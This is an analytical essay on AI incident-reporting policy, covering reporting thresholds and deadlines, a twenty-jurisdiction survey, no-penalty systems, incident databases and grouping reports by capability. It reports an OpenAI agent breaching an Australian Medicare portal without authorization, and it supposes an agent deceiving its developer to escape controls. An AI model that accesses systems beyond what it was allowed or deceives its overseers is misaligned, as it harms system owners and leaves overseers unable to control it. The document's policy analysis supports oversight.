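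High thresholds serve a purpose, because an office that received a report of every bad output would soon have more reports than it could read, as curl's maintainers did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but necessary, and mentions the number of users affected as one possible measure. A cumulative threshold of that kind could require a developer to file one report once a fault had harmed, say, 1,000 people. The office would then learn of the fault without receiving 1,000 reports.

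The wording of a threshold also affects what companies do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes American state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies then did not report thefts even when the intruder had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI law that exempts misuse by users could also leave harms unreported, since a company can describe almost any harmful picture as misuse.

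### The Medicare breach as a test of deadlines

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

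Any of the fixed deadlines would have required a report much sooner, provided that OpenAI knew what had happened. If it knew by 30 June, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 3 July and California's 15-day deadline on 15 July, at least 48 days before the government found out. If OpenAI discovered the breach only in September, no deadline that starts when the company learns of a breach would have helped, and the company would have needed better monitoring of its agents.

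The thresholds are a bigger obstacle than the deadlines. The two American laws list cyberattacks carried out without human oversight, but a breach with minor effects falls far short of their thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It might still count if the agent had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls and so shown a greater catastrophic risk. The EU's code sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is doubtful that a minor one in Australia would qualify.

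Even a punctual report might not have reached the people who needed it. A Californian report would have gone to Sacramento and a European one to Brussels, and none of the four duties requires a developer to tell the owner of the system its agent entered. New York's office will be able to pass reports to other government bodies, but it won't have to. In Australia itself, Schwab and colleagues found only non-binding guidance on incident reporting by AI providers. (Ordinary privacy or computer-crime law may have imposed other duties.)

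A small breach of this kind is also a warning, since an agent that enters one government system without authorization may enter another where the damage is worse. A reporting threshold based only on damage already done leaves out such breaches.

### What twenty jurisdictions require

Schwab and colleagues read the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions as they stood on 30 July 2026. The twenty included the EU, Britain, India, Japan and Brazil, but not the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading models. The researchers found 27 operative provisions that require or recommend some form of serious incident reporting.

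Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence for failing to report. Three, all in EU law, carry fines. Two Brazilian provisions can lead to an order to correct the problem, and under one Indian provision an online intermediary can lose its safe harbour. The other two, also Indian, impose no penalties by design.

Only three provisions include both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the AI Act, and the third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with their own use of generative AI. Outside the EU, no AI provider in the sample is currently legally required to report a serious incident. Eight jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, have no reporting provision.

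Schwab and colleagues argue that a company can't breach a duty with no stated deadline. This goes a little too far, because a regulator could surely persuade a court that three months is "undue delay". But the regulator would have to argue the point in every case, while a missed 72-hour deadline is easy to prove.

Several countries send AI reports through channels built for other problems, such as data breaches, cyberattacks or financial crime. This is quick to set up, and the regulator already knows the companies. But companies still only have to report the kinds of events those channels were built for. A chatbot that makes fake nudes may not cause a data breach, service outage or suspicious payment, so nobody would have to report it. Israel's financial crime authority avoided part of this problem by telling firms to report suspicions that involve generative AI or deepfakes.

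The survey counts provisions, so a weak recommendation counts as much as a strict law. General laws that don't mention AI may also require some reports. Regardless of the counts, the survey's most important finding for generated images is that every duty concerns one organisation's own model, product or service, and none creates a body to combine reports from several organisations. If the same fault appears in four companies' products, each company may report a minor problem.

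### Reporting without punishment

India's government guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents in which a report carries no threat of a penalty. A committee on AI in Indian finance likewise recommended "a tolerant, good-faith approach to encourage timely disclosure". India is the only jurisdiction in the survey that deliberately left out penalties.

Experience in other industries partly supports this choice. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines and railways, and identified seven choices that the designer of such a system has to make.

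| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Goal | Learn from incidents, or hold someone responsible |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or outsiders; a company, a regulator or another body |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| Stage of harm | A hazard, exposure to it, a near miss or actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
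| What follows | Sharing, publication, an audit or regulatory action |

The goal of a reporting system affects most of the other choices in its design. People report their own mistakes more readily if nobody will punish them, but a regulator that wants to hold a company responsible needs names and the power to act. Few systems serve both goals well, so Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each.

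The best-known system for learning from safety incidents is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received over two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The railways copied the model, also under NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part. Participation among AI developers may be similarly low, since they compete fiercely and often keep technical details secret.

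Near misses are a strong argument for the no-penalty approach. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm. A system that collects only reports of serious harm would miss nearly all of those warnings. No rule in the survey of twenty jurisdictions makes reporting a near miss mandatory.

Wei and Heim also show why a single reporting channel is not enough. In a European poll, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. Someone who finds a fake nude of herself will probably complain to the platform or the app first, so regulators will see little unless companies have to pass on what they learn. But too many channels cause trouble. American companies face at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, from 22 agencies.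 The Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this problem for chemical spills and rail accidents by taking every report and forwarding it to the right agency.

India's approach works well when engineers notice a fault that their employer also wants to fix. It works much less well in Grok's case, because the harmful feature brought X traffic and the company had little reason to report it voluntarily. A government could waive the penalty for a company that promptly reports an incident and impose a large one on a company that hides it. The company would still be liable to the people it had harmed.

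Wei and Heim did not weigh the benefits of reporting systems against their costs, and aviation is an unusually favourable example. Their evidence is more useful for designing a reporting system than for judging whether one would reduce harm from AI.

### What happens after an incident

Most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from databases of news stories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the reported responses to incidents from 9,705 entries in three such databases, with one article per entry. The model found a response in about 6,900 entries, and the researchers classified 6,893 of them. Investigation was the most common type of response. Legal or regulatory action appeared in 34% to 45% of the classified entries, depending on the database, and outright denial or avoidance in 3% to 4%.

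Between 20% and 25% of the classified entries reported that someone had restricted, disabled or withdrawn the system. That is about 14% to 18% of all 9,705 entries, though some entries without a response may not describe a real incident.

These figures probably undercount the systems that companies repair, because lawsuits make news while a company may retrain a model without telling anyone. They probably undercount denial too, since the press rarely covers a company's silence. The classification seems reasonably sound, because the software agreed with each of two human reviewers more closely than the reviewers agreed with each other.

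The databases record what people announced, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether companies kept their promises or whether the repairs worked. One of their examples does include repairs. In 2023, after a breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and restored the service that spring. Incident records would be far more useful if they included the repair and the result of a later test instead of ending with the announcement.

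### Why raw counts mislead

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. That rise of 55% doesn't show that AI became more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a count combines three things, which can be written as a product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that someone records

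If use doubles and journalists become twice as interested, the count quadruples even though the system is exactly as safe as before.

Mengesha and colleagues tested their approach on conversations in which American users told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
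| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

Judging by the database alone, chatbots seem to have become six times worse. According to the estimates, they became considerably safer per conversation, but so many more people used them that total harm still grew. Both trends matter because a developer should know that its repairs are helping, and a health service should know that more people need help.

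The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures about ChatGPT to every chatbot, and most of the estimated improvement is based on OpenAI's own tests. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they estimated a 59% chance that use was rising while harm per use was falling, and a 32% chance that the data were inconclusive.

Counts are even less informative for sexual deepfakes. A database may have one entry for a single fake nude at a school and one entry for the millions of images that Grok posted. It may also have several entries for one lawsuit because several articles covered it. For harms as common as sexual deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys of the public and data from platforms instead of incident reports. Surveys can measure how many people a harm affects, but reports are still needed to find out which tool caused it and how.

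### Grouping reports by capability

A regulator could give each harmful ability a single public number, however many incidents it causes, as the CVE catalogue does for software flaws. Financial rules in Europe and Britain offer another precedent, because they require firms to combine incidents to find a common cause, according to Schwab and colleagues.

The hardest part is deciding which reports belong together. "This model makes images" is too broad a group, and a separate group for every wording of a prompt is too narrow. A practical rule would be to combine two reports if one repair should stop both. Ten prompts that undress people in uploaded photographs would then form one group, while a tool that invents sexual images from a written description might need another. The work could go as follows:

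1. Remove duplicates, such as five complaints about the same picture.
2. Record the system, its version, what the user supplied and what came out.
3. Form provisional groups, then check by lawful tests whether the reports in each group share a cause.
4. Open one record for the capability, with the number of people harmed, the amount of use, each repair and the results of later tests.
5. Reopen the record if new reports arrive after a repair.

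Suppose a regulator receives 1,200 reports of fake nudes in a month, and 300 are duplicates. Of the other 900, each about a different person, 600 come from one photo-editing tool, 200 from services that share an open-weight model, and 100 from unknown sources. If the law treats each incident separately, the regulator has 900 cases with one victim each. Grouping the reports by capability would show that one tool harmed 600 people and that one shared model was used to harm another 200, so the regulator would know whom to ask for a repair.

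The record should also include the amount of use. Suppose the tool's users edited a million photographs that month and there were 600 reports, or 6 for every 10,000 edits. The company then adds a filter and a paywall, and the next month there are 150 reports from 500,000 edits. Reports have fallen by 75%, but the rate has only halved, to 3 per 10,000. Part of the fall in reports came from the drop in use, and even the lower rate could mean that victims had given up reporting.

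The regulator should do the grouping, because a company could split one fault into many small groups to keep each below a reporting threshold. A regulator can also recognise when several services share an open-weight model, which no single service may notice. It could publish the record for a capability without names or pictures, and leave out working prompts until the company had fixed the fault. Each victim would still need her own case to have existing pictures removed.
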